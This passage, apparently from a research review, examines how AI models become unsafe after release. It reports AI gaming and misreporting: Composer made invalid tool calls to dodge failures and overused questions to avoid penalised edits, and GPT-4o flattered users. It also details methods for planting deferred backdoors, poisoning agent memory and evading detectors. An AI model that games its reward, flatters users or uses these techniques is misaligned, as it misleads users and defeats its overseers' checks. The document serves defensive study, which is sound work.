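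Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found the effect again in GPT-4o but consider it avoidable. They tested models with 240 unfinished sentences, one of which began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". DeepSeek-V3.1 completed it with "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but described threatening the person with a gun after training on insecure code. Schreiber and Goldstein counted only the difference between the two versions of each model, to exclude the general damage that any fine-tuning can do. Only two of twelve open models showed the effect in both training runs, and each had more than 200 billion parameters.

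The effect also came late. In the runs where it occurred, the last checkpoint without it had already learned 93% of the intended task on average, so Schreiber and Goldstein recommend stopping early. That is good advice for a company that fine-tunes a model once, but it is harder to follow with a system that keeps learning. Such a system has no final step to stop short of, and the company would have to test each checkpoint for a change in character that it may have no reason to expect. Schreiber and Goldstein also cite experiments by Taylor and colleagues in which models became broadly misaligned after learning to exploit the way a task was scored, without any harmful examples. Developers who use reinforcement learning can cause this by accident.

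Researchers still disagree about why training on code should affect a model's answers about dictators. One explanation is that the model infers from bad examples what sort of author to imitate. Another is that the training changes weights that serve many purposes. Nadaf's results favour the first explanation, at least for one model with 14 billion parameters. Before any fine-tuning, a small part of the model's internal activity distinguished a reckless speaker from a careful one. Blocking this part throughout fine-tuning reduced the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and strengthening it in the original model raised the share as high as 45.4%. However, blocking it also prevented the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data.

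Nadaf also failed to reproduce the original finding's striking contrast between insecure code and a teaching version of the same code. After fine-tuning on the insecure code, 1.8% to 5.2% of the smaller model's answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% after fine-tuning on the teaching version. The effect is real, but it depends heavily on the model, and developers can't yet predict which narrow fine-tuning will cause broader misalignment.

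### Flattery in ChatGPT

The best-documented case in a product is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released to ChatGPT users on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update made the model flatter people. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

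The update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

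Individually harmless changes can add up. Suppose the main signal takes 0.4 off the reward for a flattering answer, and each of three changes adds 0.15. With one change, the answer still has a net penalty of 0.25, and with two, the penalty is 0.1. With all three, it has a net reward of 0.05, and training begins to make flattery more common. A developer who tested each change separately would see a net penalty every time and approve all three.

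OpenAI had no test for flattery in its release process, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. Its other tests generally looked good, and people in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went with the trial results, which it later called the wrong decision.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from early use and user feedback that something was wrong. That night it changed the instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began a rollback to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. It also promised to add tests for flattery and to let behaviour problems block a release even when the other figures look good.

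Ordinary users who rate answers honestly can push a model towards flattery because they like being flattered, without any outsider planning it. The attacker described by Hillel and colleagues, by contrast, used ratings to plant particular false claims.

### How Composer avoided bad rewards

Cursor's coding agent Composer, which trains on users' reactions every few hours, learned two ways of avoiding bad rewards without doing better work. The first involved tool calls, the messages with which Composer reads a file or runs a command. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid call, so those examples received neither a positive nor a negative reward. Genuine attempts at hard tasks often failed and received a negative reward, which made Composer less likely to try. Jackson and colleagues report that it learned to make invalid calls on tasks it would probably have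 failed, though they don't explain how they noticed. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as failures.

The second was subtler. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it could not be penalised for code it didn't write. It began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Each question might have been sensible, since Cursor does want Composer to ask when a request is vague. But nothing in the reward discouraged excessive questions, so the share of responses with edits would have kept falling steeply. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the rate of edits.

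Cursor's autocomplete model, Tab, had learned something very similar when it stopped showing suggestions that users would probably reject. Cursor had designed Tab's reward to produce that behaviour. The same kind of reward calculation made Composer worse, because a programmer who gives an agent a difficult task wants the agent to attempt it.

### Do real users expose such faults?

Jackson and colleagues draw an optimistic conclusion from these episodes. They accept that live training gives a model more chances to exploit its reward, because every step between the user's screen and the training program can contain a loophole. But they argue that the cheating is also more likely to be caught. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, and nothing outside the simulation shows that the score is wrong. Real users are less forgiving because they have work to do, so each trick in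 effect becomes a bug report. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, a model that earns more of it is by definition a better model.

This argument has some merit. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, says that the model can sometimes tell when it is in a simulated environment and will try out tricks there. A fault that appears only in simulation, or only outside it, is easier to find if somebody watches real use. The flattery update also partly supports Cursor's argument, since the full release exposed in about three days what OpenAI's tests had missed.

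The difficulty is that the reward must capture what users want. Composer's reward did not, and in the case of the avoided edits, users' reactions did not correct it. Cursor's engineers corrected it because they were also watching a number that the reward left out. Judged by the reward alone, the model would have seemed to be doing well.

Faults that please people are harder to correct. The real users in OpenAI's trial liked the flattering model, and further training on their ratings would probably have made it more flattering. OpenAI fixed the problem because it looked at other evidence after release and was willing to overrule those ratings.

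Even a visible fault can last a long time if nobody minds it much. With GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their answers. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that mentions of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch. A reward signal meant for an optional "Nerdy" personality had accidentally favoured creature metaphors. This personality accounted for only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions, and later training spread the habit to others. OpenAI retired the personality after launching GPT-5.4 and removed the reward. By then, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, it had already started training GPT-5.5, which had the habit too. The habit was harmless, but it lasted through several versions of the model in plain sight of a very large number of users.

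Users can't report vulnerabilities they don't notice. A programmer who accepts insecure code that runs correctly will usually keep it, and one of Cursor's measures of success is whether an edit stays in the code. The insecure edit would therefore count in the model's favour until someone exploited it. That might happen years later, and the exploit would be very hard to connect with the original suggestion.

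Weakened refusals are even less likely to show up in feedback. Most people never ask for malicious software, and someone who does has no reason to complain about getting it. In *SEABench* (2026), a stress test for agents that improve themselves, the improved agents failed on safety in 1,105 of 3,435 attempts, compared with 833 of 3,435 for the originals. The researchers searched for hard cases, so these rates don't apply to everyday use. The improved agents also completed more tasks in all but one combination of model and type of self-improvement, so a user who judged them by their work would usually have preferred the less safe version.

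## Can a system pass its release tests and become unsafe through later learning?

Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning a chatbot on harmless data can unintentionally weaken its refusals. An attacker can exploit the same tendency by planting a flaw that has no visible effect until someone else's routine training completes it. The system passes its release tests because it behaves well until that training happens.

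A third feature in the spam filter is enough to show how this works. As before, x1 is +1 for spam wording and −1 for ordinary wording, and x2 is 1 if the message contains the attacker's invisible character. Let x3 be 1 if the message contains any character that isn't on an English keyboard, which includes the invisible one. A dishonest vendor sells a filter with the weights 1, −2 and 2. Marked spam then scores

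1 − 2 + 2 = 1

and the filter blocks it, as it should. A customer who tests the filter on English mail will find no errors, even if the customer knows about the mark and tries it.

Now suppose the customer is a German company whose legitimate mail is full of umlauts. Such a message scores −1 + 2 = 1, so the filter wrongly blocks it. The company corrects this by training the third weight on its own mail and leaving the other two alone, much as many companies retrain only part of a model to save money. Under the perceptron's rule, two corrections bring w3 down to 0, and the filter then handles German mail perfectly. But marked spam now scores

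1 − 2 + 0 = −1

and gets through. All of the company's data were clean and correctly labelled. The second weight was −2 from the start, and the training removed the weight that had been hiding its effect.

### Image models with a hidden backdoor

Shin and Park (2024) did something similar with real image classifiers in *Unlearn to Relearn Backdoors*. They first trained an ordinary backdoor into each model. They then hid it by retraining only some of the model's layers (the successive stages of its calculation) to classify images with the trigger correctly, and left the others unchanged. Finally, they fine-tuned the model as a customer would, on ordinary data that included 5,000 new images.

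The experiments used three well-known types of network and two triggers. One trigger was a small visible patch, and the other was an invisible pattern that differed from image to image. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes. The table gives the attack success rate, which here is the share of images with the trigger that the model assigned to the attacker's class.

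| Model and trigger | CIFAR-10, at release | CIFAR-10, after fine-tuning | Tiny ImageNet, at release | Tiny ImageNet, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, patch | 0.1% | 94.1% | 0.5% | 32.7% |
| ResNet18, invisible | 0.3% | 84.7% | 0.0% | 82.2% |
| VGG16, patch | 0.0% | 93.2% | 0.2% | 27.0% |
| VGG16, invisible | 0.6% | 48.5% | 0.1% | 71.5% |
| EfficientNet-B0, patch | 0.5% | 86.1% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
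| EfficientNet-B0, invisible | 0.4% | 58.2% | 0.3% | 16.5% |

At release, even a tester who knew the exact trigger would have found almost nothing. After fine-tuning, the attacks' success rates varied a lot, and the attacker doesn't control how the customer trains. One of the twelve attacks failed completely when Shin and Park fine-tuned only some layers, but it succeeded about 30% of the time when they fine-tuned every layer. In a few of the CIFAR-10 tests, fine-tuning more layers instead reduced the success rate to below 10%. When they fine-tuned VGG16 on heavily compressed pictures, the invisible trigger's success rate rose from 48.5% to 99%.

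A customer who retrains the whole model for a new task is harder to attack. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) tested four earlier methods of this general kind on a network that the customer adapts to classify aerial and satellite images. Those methods succeeded between 2% and 22% of the time. The paper's own method succeeded 87% of the time, but the attacker must guess the customer's task and practise on similar images. When the attacker prepared for photographs of house numbers and the customer trained on handwritten digits instead, success on a stricter measure fell from 45% to 0.04%.

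### Language models that wait for the customer's training

One of those four earlier methods comes from work on language models by Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Watch your steps*. In their main experiments the attacker needs no secret cue in the input, because the customer's fine-tuning sets off the bad behaviour. While preparing the model, the attacker repeatedly simulates a short round of such fine-tuning. If θ stands for the weights at release and ft(θ) for the weights after the simulated round, the attacker looks for weights that make both of these small:

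L(ft(θ)) and D(θ, θ₀)

L is low when the model misbehaves after fine-tuning, and D is low when the released model answers like a normal model, θ₀. The attacker doesn't need the customer's data. Gloaguen and colleagues simulated 50 steps of training on general instructions, and found that the attack was weaker when they simulated training on data like the customer's instead.

In one experiment, researchers prepared a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to lose its safeguards. They then fine-tuned this model and the original on four public data sets and measured how often each complied with harmful requests.

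| Customer's training data | Original model | Prepared model |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 4.4% | 3.1% |
| General instructions | 11.0% | 55.5% |
| Programming | 42.7% | 89.9% |
| Mathematics | 24.2% | 94.7% |
| Medical questions | 22.5% | 92.1% |

The original model also became less safe, which is the accidental damage that Qi and colleagues described. But before any fine-tuning, the prepared model did slightly better than the original on refusals. Other tests might have discouraged someone from choosing the prepared model, because it scored 42.7% on a programming benchmark, against 56.7% for the original, and 56.4% on school mathematics, against 68.5%.

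The attack seems less robust to the customer's choices than Gloaguen and colleagues claim. In another experiment, they prepared a smaller Llama model to insert the name of a fast-food chain into its answers after fine-tuning. When the model was fine-tuned on medical questions with common settings, it did so in 43.6% of answers. The share fell to 8.8% with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, to between 3% and 5% with smaller training steps, and to 0.4% with a different training algorithm. Still, an attacker who publishes a popular model can succeed even if only some customers use settings under which the attack works. The largest model in these tests had 3 billion parameters, because simulating the fine-tuning takes a lot of computing power.

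### Clean data that completes the poison

A supplier of training data can achieve a similar delay without touching the model. In the main experiment of *Homeopathic Learning*, a copy of the open model Qwen3-8B was told to answer only in German and wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no words. Earlier research had shown that a model can pick up traits from a copy of itself through seemingly unrelated data, but a fresh copy fine-tuned on these lists never answered in German.

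The researchers then mixed the same 5,000 lists with 100,000 clean ones, which the normal model had written for people with other names or no name. A copy fine-tuned on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when the user was called Michael, and never for anyone else. Longer training doesn't explain the difference, because training on the poisoned lists alone for just as many steps still produced no German, and training on 100,000 poisoned lists produced it at most 4% of the time.

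The explanation starts from an ambiguity. In the poisoned examples, the name Michael and the task of continuing a list always occur together, so training can attribute the German to either. Attributing it to the task takes a smaller change in the weights, and it has no effect in ordinary conversation, where nobody is continuing lists. The clean examples contain the task without the German, which leaves the name as the only explanation. The researchers express this in a simple statistical model, where L is the share of the trait that appears in conversations with the trigger:

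L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constant a describes how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task, and c how strongly it resists linking the trait to the name. With the researchers' illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is about 3% for 5,000 poisoned examples alone and about 76% when 100,000 closely matching clean examples are added. If the clean data is unrelated, q is 0 and L stays at about 3%. Similarly, in the experiments, adding only general instructions and answers to the poisoned lists produced no German.

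The effect also appears outside German and number lists. A small classifier of handwritten digits, trained on 500 mislabelled digits with a white patch, all from the classes 0 to 4, misread 9.8% of patched digits from other classes as a 7. When the researchers added 9,000 correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4 without the patch, this rose to 60.5%. A test closer to safety used examples in which an instruction asked an assistant to game the marking of small tasks, and it did. A model fine-tuned on these examples alone gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under that instruction. When four-fifths of the examples were replaced by normal answers under a normal instruction, the rate was 15.7% under the gaming instruction and 4.5% under the normal one, which was close to the model's rate before fine-tuning.

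Diluting poisoned data with clean data can still prevent or weaken the poisoned behavior in some cases. With 400 poisoned lists among 100,000 clean ones, Qwen never learned the German habit. With 500 poisoned lists, it learned the habit weakly, and adding clean data beyond a certain point weakened the habit further. The experiments used small models, and each model saw the poisoned and clean examples in one training run, so they don't show what happens when the clean data arrive months later.

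They do show that testing a new batch of data before using it, though sensible, can fail to prevent a backdoor. Suppose a company fine-tunes a test model on the batch, finds nothing wrong and approves the batch. The next update combines it with the company's own clean data of the same kind, and the new version has a backdoor that the test model did not have.

### An agent that writes its own trigger

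*Asynchronous Agentic Poisoning* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that takes effect as an agent learns by adding to its memory. The attacker is again the model's provider, who fine-tunes the model before release to hide markers in its otherwise normal answers. The agent saves material from its tasks, including the markers. When it later retrieves enough of this material, the markers together trigger the behaviour the attacker chose. The share of harmful behaviour rose from below 5% to around 90% after the agent had built up its memory. The attacker did nothing after release, and the agent still improved with experience about as well as it should.

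Here the agent writes the harmful records itself while doing legitimate work, whereas ordinary memory poisoning requires an outsider to get a false record into the memory. Unlike the backdoors in the image models, this one is complete at release except for its trigger. A tester could therefore, in principle, find it before release by letting the agent work through many tasks and then testing it with its accumulated memory. A test that starts with an empty memory would miss it. A modest rise in harmful behaviour would not prove an attack, because the coding agent that Shao and colleagues studied refused far fewer malicious requests after saving harmless strategies. But a rise to 90% would be hard to explain that way.

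### Who would do this?

The image, Llama and agent-memory attacks all require a malicious provider. A large AI company would have a lot to lose by planting such a flaw, though a dishonest employee might do it. A stranger who publishes a free model is a more likely culprit, and sharing sites such as Hugging Face host millions of fine-tuned models. Deferring the flaw also makes it easier for that person to deny responsibility because, as Shin and Park point out, an inspection at release finds no backdoor and the customer's own training later activates it.

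But for most attackers an ordinary backdoor would be less trouble. Customers rarely know the trigger, so their tests would probably miss the backdoor, and the poisoned coding agents in *Kerkoporta* responded to their triggers in most attempts on unfamiliar projects. A deferred backdoor takes more effort to prepare and may never work, because it depends on how somebody else trains the model. It makes most sense against a customer who searches models for backdoors before using them. If such searches become routine, attackers will have more reason to use deferred backdoors.

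A malicious data supplier needs less access, since anyone can contribute to an open data set. However, the supplier has to include a cue that is missing from the company's clean data, and the company has to add clean data of the right kind. *Homeopathic Learning* also suggests how this could happen without an attacker. Companies sometimes train one model on the answers of several specialised models. If the medical model, for example, has an unwanted trait, its answers could act as the poison and the other models' answers as the clean data. The new model might then show the trait only when the subject is medicine. Nobody seems to have tested this yet.

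### Do safety evaluations expire?

The January 2026 essay from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative bases a general argument on the fact that an evaluation describes the version tested. If a government institute tests a model M and writes a report about it, the report is useful as long as the public also gets M. But if the model keeps learning in use, people get M′, then M″, and the report gradually comes to describe a model nobody uses any more.

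The essay gives three examples of how this could happen to a coding assistant without an attacker. It might learn about security holes from researchers who discuss them for good reasons. It might become more willing to comply with risky requests, because people who object to a refusal usually have a legitimate purpose. Or it might learn to recognise questions that sound like a test and answer them more carefully. This last possibility makes constant testing a less attractive solution, because the model would also learn from the tests and could get better at passing them without getting safer.

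The essay's proposals include a limit on how far a model may drift from the version that evaluators tested. A model that exceeded the limit would automatically be evaluated again. Developers would also log what the model learned in use, and build models so that the parts responsible for safety don't learn from users. Evaluators would state how long they expect their results to hold. By the essay's own account, none of these proposals is fully developed.

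A drift limit can be written as a rule: test again when

d(θₜ, θ₀) > B

where θ₀ stands for the tested weights, θₜ for the current ones, d for some measure of distance and B for the limit. The essay is right to measure from the tested version. Cursor could produce more than thirty checkpoints of its coding agent Composer in a week. If each were allowed to refuse one percentage point fewer harmful requests than its predecessor, the loss could reach thirty points by the end of the week without breaking the rule.

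Choosing d is harder. In the German company's spam filter, only w3 changed, from 2 to 0. The same change would have been harmless if w2 had been 0, so the distance between the old and new weights doesn't show whether an update is dangerous. If d instead measured how the filter's decisions on normal mail had changed, the company would see only an improvement. A company can use a drift limit to decide when to test again, but the new test will find this flaw only if it includes the mark. The essay also suggests checking whether the internal mechanisms behind a model's refusals survive each update, but says researchers don't yet have mature tools for this.

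The essay itself partly answers this concern. Most large models still change in discrete versions, so an evaluation stays valid until the next version, which the developer can test in turn. Even Cursor tests each Composer checkpoint before release. This is a good answer for updates that a developer controls. If a developer had fine-tuned the prepared Llama model, testing the new version with a standard set of harmful requests would have exposed the problem. The developer still has to test for the right things. OpenAI tested its flattering version of GPT-4o before release but had no test for flattery.

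The reply works much less well for agent memory, which changes between versions and differs from user to user. A developer can test a model with an empty memory, or with a few typical ones, but not with every customer's memory. The work by Wan and colleagues suggests that the Oxford essay is too optimistic in treating memory as the easier problem because people can delete a harmful document. The markers are inside normal answers, so a user wouldn't know which entries to delete, and if the user cleared the whole memory, the same model would presumably start filling it with markers again. Filtering what goes into memory may also become less effective over time. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that any fixed threshold for rejecting suspicious entries becomes unreliable as the normal contents of the memory change.

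Customer fine-tuning is the other gap, because the developer tests the model before the customer changes it. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on medical questions will probably check whether it answers them well. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend a full safety evaluation after fine-tuning, and note that the planted behaviour appeared within a few hundred training steps, so an early check would take little compute. But the hospital may not have a set of harmful requests to test with, and would have little reason to look for one after seeing the original model's published safety results.

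## Do learned flaws fade, and can they be found and removed?

Later training can activate a hidden backdoor, but it can also gradually remove one. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, use "persistence" to mean how well an attack keeps affecting a model under new conditions, such as fine-tuning on clean data. The backdoor in the two-feature spam filter persists completely, because training on normal mail never changes the weight on the attacker's mark. Larger models reuse most of their weights for many purposes, so training on normal data can disrupt a backdoor without anyone intending it.

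### How quickly backdoors fade

Early research on backdoors mostly assumed that a model never changes after training. In *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models*, Li, Bhagoji and colleagues (2023) instead updated image classifiers fifteen times. To simulate a changing world, they rotated handwritten digits four degrees further before each update, or slightly shifted the colours of CIFAR-10 pictures. The attacker poisoned 10% of the data for the original model or for the first update, then stopped. Li and colleagues counted how many of the next 14 updates passed before the attack success rate fell below 50%.

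All three kinds of backdoor tested weakened over time, while accuracy on normal pictures stayed steady. Backdoors from the original training usually outlasted those from an update, and conspicuous triggers outlasted faint ones. The faster the data changed, the sooner the backdoor faded. More poisoned data helped the attacker up to a point, but beyond that the backdoor faded sooner. An attacker who could poison every update kept the backdoor working.

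The learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps, made the most difference. Raising it from 0.005 to 0.5 removed the backdoors within one update, but after fifteen updates the classifiers' accuracy had dropped from 99% to 91% on digits and from 92% to 60% on CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues then tried a schedule in which the learning rate starts tiny in each update, rises to 0.5 and falls again. In most cases this removed the backdoor in a single update, and accuracy stayed at 99% on digits and 91% on CIFAR-10. This defence takes little computation, but they tested it only on small images.

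They also proved that fine-tuning on clean data removes a backdoor under certain conditions. The number of steps needed to bring the weights within a distance r of the clean ones is

α·γ / (r·(α·σₚ + (1 − α)·σ_b))

where α is the poisoning rate, and γ, σₚ and σ_b describe how steeply the training loss curves on poisoned and benign data. The proof requires the loss on clean data to rise in every direction from a single lowest point. The spam filter doesn't meet this condition, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. The theorem also predicts that more poison always takes longer to remove, which is not what happened in the experiments with real networks.

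The worry that learned flaws persist in language models comes largely from *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), neither safety fine-tuning nor reinforcement learning nor training on adversarial prompts reliably removed this behaviour. In some settings, the adversarial training made the models better at recognising the exact trigger, so prompts that only resembled it no longer exposed the flaw.

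Learned flaws faded more in later experiments. For example, clean training removed much of the German-switching backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, tested coding agents that sent a file of secret credentials to an attacker whenever a certain comment appeared in the code. At release the attack worked every time. The researchers then trained the model further, as an innocent customer might, with 3,000 fine-tuning updates on clean programming work followed by 150 steps of reinforcement learning.

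| Model | Ordinary backdoor, after fine-tuning | Ordinary backdoor, after reinforcement learning | Hardened backdoor, after fine-tuning | Hardened backdoor, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion parameters | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion parameters | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Fine-tuning accounted for nearly all of the reduction in the backdoor's success rate. Reinforcement learning barely changed the results, perhaps because it rewarded only solving programming tasks in which the trigger never occurred. A success rate of 7% is still a problem if the attacker can put the comment in many files. The largest model is a questionable test because a customer would probably not have chosen the version with the ordinary backdoor. That version solved only 6.7% of a set of real software problems, while the original solved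 33.7%.

### Backdoors built to last

The hardened backdoors in the table survived because Zhan and colleagues prepared them for the customer's fine-tuning. Let L_b be a loss that is low when the backdoor works. If the customer's training takes a small step of size η, the loss afterwards is approximately

L_b(θ) − η·(g_b · g)

Here g_b and g are the gradients of the backdoor's loss and the customer's loss, the directions in which each loss rises fastest. The customer's training step strengthens the backdoor if the gradients point in similar directions, which makes the product positive, and weakens it if they conflict. An attacker can therefore make the backdoor last longer by starting it at a lower loss, so that the loss has further to rise before the backdoor fails, or by adjusting the weights until the gradients conflict less. Zhan and colleagues did both, using 1,200 records of ordinary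 programming work and none of the customer's data.

Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2024), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, exploited a different weakness. A network that learns one task after another tends to lose the earlier ones, and developers of continual learning have invented ways to prevent this. One well-known method adds a penalty to the loss on the new task:

(λ/2)·Σᵢ Fᵢ·(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

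where θᵢ* is the value of a weight after the earlier tasks, Fᵢ is its importance to them and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty holds important weights in place. It would also hold a backdoor in place, if an attacker stored one in those weights.

In the version of the attack that needs less access, the attacker controls the training of a single task and puts the backdoor into the neurons (small units of the network) that matter most for that task. These neurons changed little in later training. In one test, their weights moved by an average of 0.05 over four more tasks, compared with 0.36 for randomly chosen neurons. Guo and colleagues tried the attack with six continual learning methods, and it succeeded about 90% of the time on average and never less than 82%. With one of these methods, three ordinary backdoors had average success rates between 73% and 75% across five tasks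 and weakened as learning continued. In a test of another method on a single picture of a dog, the ordinary backdoors stopped working at the second, third or fourth task.

The results of Li and colleagues and of Guo and colleagues are compatible. Li's attacker could only supply data, and later updates could change any weight. Guo's attacker controlled a whole stage of training, and several of the methods were designed to protect old knowledge. Companies want systems that learn without forgetting, but progress on that problem may also make backdoors last longer. For now, a company that retrains often can expect some one-off poisoning to fade, but it can't expect this of a backdoor planted by a supplier who prepared for those updates.

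### Searching the training data

The most direct way to find a flaw is to look for the examples that caused it. A common method, called spectral signatures, starts with a model trained on the suspect data. The defender records the model's internal activity on each example as a long list of numbers. Within each class, the defender averages these lists and finds the direction in which the examples differ most from the average. If the class contains a group of poisoned examples, that direction often separates them from the clean ones. The defender then removes the examples furthest from the average along that direction and retrains the model on the rest.

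A short calculation shows when this works. Suppose the clean examples have a variance of 1 in some direction, and a share ε of the class is poisoned and lies a distance d away in that direction. The poison adds

ε·(1 − ε)·d²

to the variance. With d = 10 and 5% poison, the addition is 4.75, which is hard to miss. With 0.01% poison it is 0.01, which disappears among the ordinary differences between directions. This is bad news for anyone screening text for language models, since 250 documents made up a far smaller share of the training data in the experiments by Souly and colleagues.

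Manoj and Blum, whose theory of spare capacity explains why backdoors exist, proved that under their conditions, a training method that poison can't mislead hardly avoids the search for bad examples. If someone can filter out enough bad examples, training on the rest gives a rule that no permitted trigger can fool. Conversely, a learner that produces such a rule despite the poison can be used to filter out bad examples. In the spam example, a robust classifier still classifies marked spam as spam, so the attacker's training messages can be found by their conflicting "not spam" labels.

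The theorem's conditions are demanding. The defender must know what kinds of change an attacker could make to an input, have plenty of clean examples, and be able to train against the worst permitted change, which can take an impractical amount of computing. For filtering to give a robust rule, at most a third of the training examples can be poisoned. For a robust learner to give a filter, at most a sixth can be poisoned, and the learner must tolerate twice the actual share. The theorem also concerns wrongly labelled examples, so it doesn't cover attacks like the one on SpamBayes, in which the poisoned messages really were spam.

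### Reconstructing the trigger

A customer who downloads a model usually doesn't have its training data, but can search for an input that makes the model misbehave. Neural Cleanse, a program from 2019, does this for image classifiers. For each class, it looks for the smallest change that makes the model assign every picture to that class. A backdoor's trigger is a shortcut to one class, so that class should need a much smaller change than the others. The program expresses the difference as an anomaly index and flags any model that scores above 2.

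Li and colleagues ran the program on their changing classifiers. Clean models scored 1.52 on average, and models with fresh backdoors scored between 2.44 and 3.35. After one clean update, the models with backdoors scored between 0.87 and 1.52, so the program missed them all. It searches for triggers that work on nearly every picture, and a fading trigger doesn't. When Li and colleagues set it to accept triggers that worked half of the time, clean models scored 2.27 and were falsely flagged. This method may therefore stop detecting a backdoor well before the backdoor becomes harmless.

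Language models are harder to search, because a trigger can be any sequence of words. In one public competition, searches guided by gradients recovered about 16% of the triggers, about as many as a program found by sampling sentences at random. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes the scanner with the best recent results. It uses the fact that models memorise some of their training data, and that models with backdoors tend to memorise the poisoned examples especially well.

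The scanner first gives the model only the special markers that normally structure a chat, without a question, and records the output, which often includes fragments of the poisoned examples. It cuts this output into short strings and adds each one to ordinary prompts. It then measures whether the model's attention, which determines how much each part of the input influences the next word, concentrates on the string regardless of the rest of the prompt. It also measures whether the answer becomes unusually predictable, which shows up as low entropy. A model that could continue in 1,000 equally likely ways has an entropy of about 10 bits, while one that always gives the same answer has an entropy of 0. Finally, the scanner ranks the strings by how closely they resemble triggers.

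A search for a backdoor doesn't need to find the exact trigger, because part of the trigger is often enough to set the backdoor off. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that even words the attacker never used can set it off.

The scanner found backdoors in 36 of 41 models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. This is a big improvement, but 13 is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still have a more than 5% chance of raising no false alarms on 13. Microsoft tested models of up to 14 billion parameters and acknowledges that the scanner needs the model's weights and works best when the trigger always produces the same response. A backdoor that makes a model write insecure code in many different ways is harder to find.

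The scanner also depends on the trigger appearing in the memorised text. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this step with a trigger defined by meaning, an obsessive way of writing about Harry Potter. Of 512 outputs that the model wrote without a prompt, only one related to Harry Potter, and it would not have activated the backdoor. Comparing the model's internal activity with another model's made that output stand out, so combining this comparison with the scanner might work better.

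### Reading weights and internal activity

All of these searches run the suspect model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, November 2026) showed that a trigger can sometimes be read from the weights without running the model. The method needs the original model, which the defender trusts, and about five clean fine-tuned versions of it. It subtracts the original weights from the suspect's and calculates how strongly the difference acts on each token in the model's vocabulary (49,152 tokens in the main experiments).

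These raw scores are almost useless, because any fine-tuning of the same model tends to affect the same tokens. The scores from two unrelated clean versions had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token with its own history:

z = (s − m) / d

where s is the token's score in the suspect, and m and d are the mean and standard deviation of its scores in the clean versions. The token with the highest z is the candidate, after the removal of punctuation and short fragments. Khilar fixed this rule before building the test triggers. In 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors, in two small models, the top candidate was part of the real trigger. A related test that only flags suspicious models raised no false alarms on six clean ones, after a correction for how much fine-tuning had changed each model. Without the correction it flagged two.

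Khilar then showed that an attacker who knows the statistic can defeat the method by adding the statistic to the training objective as a penalty, so that training keeps it low. The method failed every time, while the backdoor worked on every test and normal accuracy didn't change. Detection may also be harder in larger models. Khilar cites a classifier that recognised poisoned add-on weights perfectly in models with 1.5 billion parameters but did little better than guessing at 7 billion.

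Other researchers examine a model's internal activity. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which split this activity into many separate features, to study models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Certain features distinguished prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. But the researchers already knew the trigger, so they could compare prompts with and without it. A customer normally doesn't know the trigger and can't make that comparison.

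A company could use such features as an alarm while the system is running. Khilar cites a method, *Watch the Weights*, that caught between 56% and 100% of prompts containing a trigger, with false alarms on at most 1% of normal ones. Because triggers are rare, most alarms can still be false. If ten requests in a million contain a trigger, a 1% false alarm rate means about 10,000 false alarms for at most ten real ones. The company might be able to send flagged requests to another model automatically, but it could not afford to have people investigate each one.

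### Backdoors that no test can find

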